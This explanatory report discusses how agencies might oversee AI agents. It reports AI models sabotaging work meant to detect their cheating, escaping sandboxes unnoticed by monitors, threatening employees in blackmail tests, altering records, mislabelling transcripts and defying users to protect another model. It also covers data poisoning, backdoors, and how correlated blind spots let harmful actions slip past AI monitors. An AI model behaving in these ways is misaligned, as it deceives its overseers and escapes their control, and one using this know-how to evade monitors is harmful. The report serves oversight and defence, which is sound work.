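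Screening training data can fail as a defence, as two papers from autumn 2026 show. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write data that would make a small research model misbehave and let it practise against a safety screen. Claude succeeded, given enough attempts. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that harmful data with little effect by itself could produce a backdoor when combined with certain clean data. A police force that checked each batch of data separately could therefore miss the problem. Both studies used small models and show only that such an attack is possible, not that anyone has carried one out on a system in service.

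Models sometimes develop harmful behaviour that nobody intended. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model in real coding environments where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, then began to hide its intentions and cooperate with malicious users, although no one had trained it to do either. When researchers asked for code to detect such cheating, the model sabotaged the work about 12% of the time. The researchers largely prevented the wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting.

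### One AI watching another

People can't read everything that thousands of agents do, so developers use AI to monitor AI. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further break-ins, a first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. But Claude is related to the models it was reviewing and may share their faults.

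Suppose agents carry out a million tasks a year and do something harmful in 1,000 of them. Each monitor misses 10% of harmful actions. If the monitors make independent mistakes, a second one misses only 10 of the 100 that got past the first. Suppose instead that 80 of the 1,000 actions get past every monitor, perhaps because all the models were trained on similar data, and that each monitor independently misses about 2% of the rest. Each monitor would again miss about 100, so testing the monitors one at a time would give about the same result in both cases.

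| Number of monitors | Harmful actions missed, independent mistakes | Harmful actions missed, shared blind spot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | About 80 |
| 3 | 1 | About 80 |

If a share c of harmful actions gets past every monitor, and each monitor independently misses a share m of the rest, then n monitors together miss a share c + (1 − c)·mⁿ of all harmful actions. Adding monitors reduces the second term, but the total share missed cannot fall below c.

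Real models do share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one test set, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and wrong answers are spread evenly, two wrong models would agree by chance only a third of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Buying the monitor from another supplier should therefore help, but shared errors would limit the benefit.

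Anthropic later tested several monitors on the records of the break-ins. One type, which read the models' reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's statement that the targets were simulated as true. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught this behaviour reliably. Case studies on Anthropic's research blog also describe models that went against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, and agents that altered records or mislabelled a transcript.

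Monitoring AI models may also be getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report for AISI that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they had expected. In one test, they had models try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment meant to confine them, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. The results given here come from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. However, Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The developer's safeguards were switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated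 steps.

A firewall that blocks every unapproved address would be a more independent check than another AI, because it doesn't process the agent's reasons and so can't be swayed by a bad argument. An agency can also test its monitors with planted cases, as it can test human reviewers, and count how many cases all of them miss. That count matters more than how many each monitor misses alone.

### Reasons for optimism

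Newer models behave better on several of these measures. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a different test with a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Anthropic also had an AI model review about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on seven.

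Some of this improvement may be the models getting better at recognising tests. That is hard to rule out for Anthropic's blackmail test, in which a model can threaten an employee to get its way. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has achieved a perfect score on it, according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. But when Anthropic released Haiku 4.5, the model that sent the tip to Philadelphia, it didn't publish its full results on this group of tests, because the model's responses had so often mentioned a suspected test. Willison quotes the company as saying it did not trust the results to represent real situations.

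There is better evidence that some training methods work outside the test they were designed for. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found that training a model on cases resembling a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which were very different from the test cases, reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero.

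Investigators can also learn more from an AI's mistake than from a person's, because they can put the AI back in the same situation many times and change one detail to see what caused the mistake. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5. Nobody can do this with a police officer who has shot someone. Once developers find a fault, they can correct it in every copy of the AI. Until they do, every copy has the fault, which is more dangerous in an army than one reckless soldier.

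Ordinary security would also have prevented much of the harm. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that detects when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. A police force could similarly isolate an agent that summarises case files. It is much harder to isolate one that must search outside databases, contact other agencies or direct drones, because it needs the same access that made the break-ins possible.
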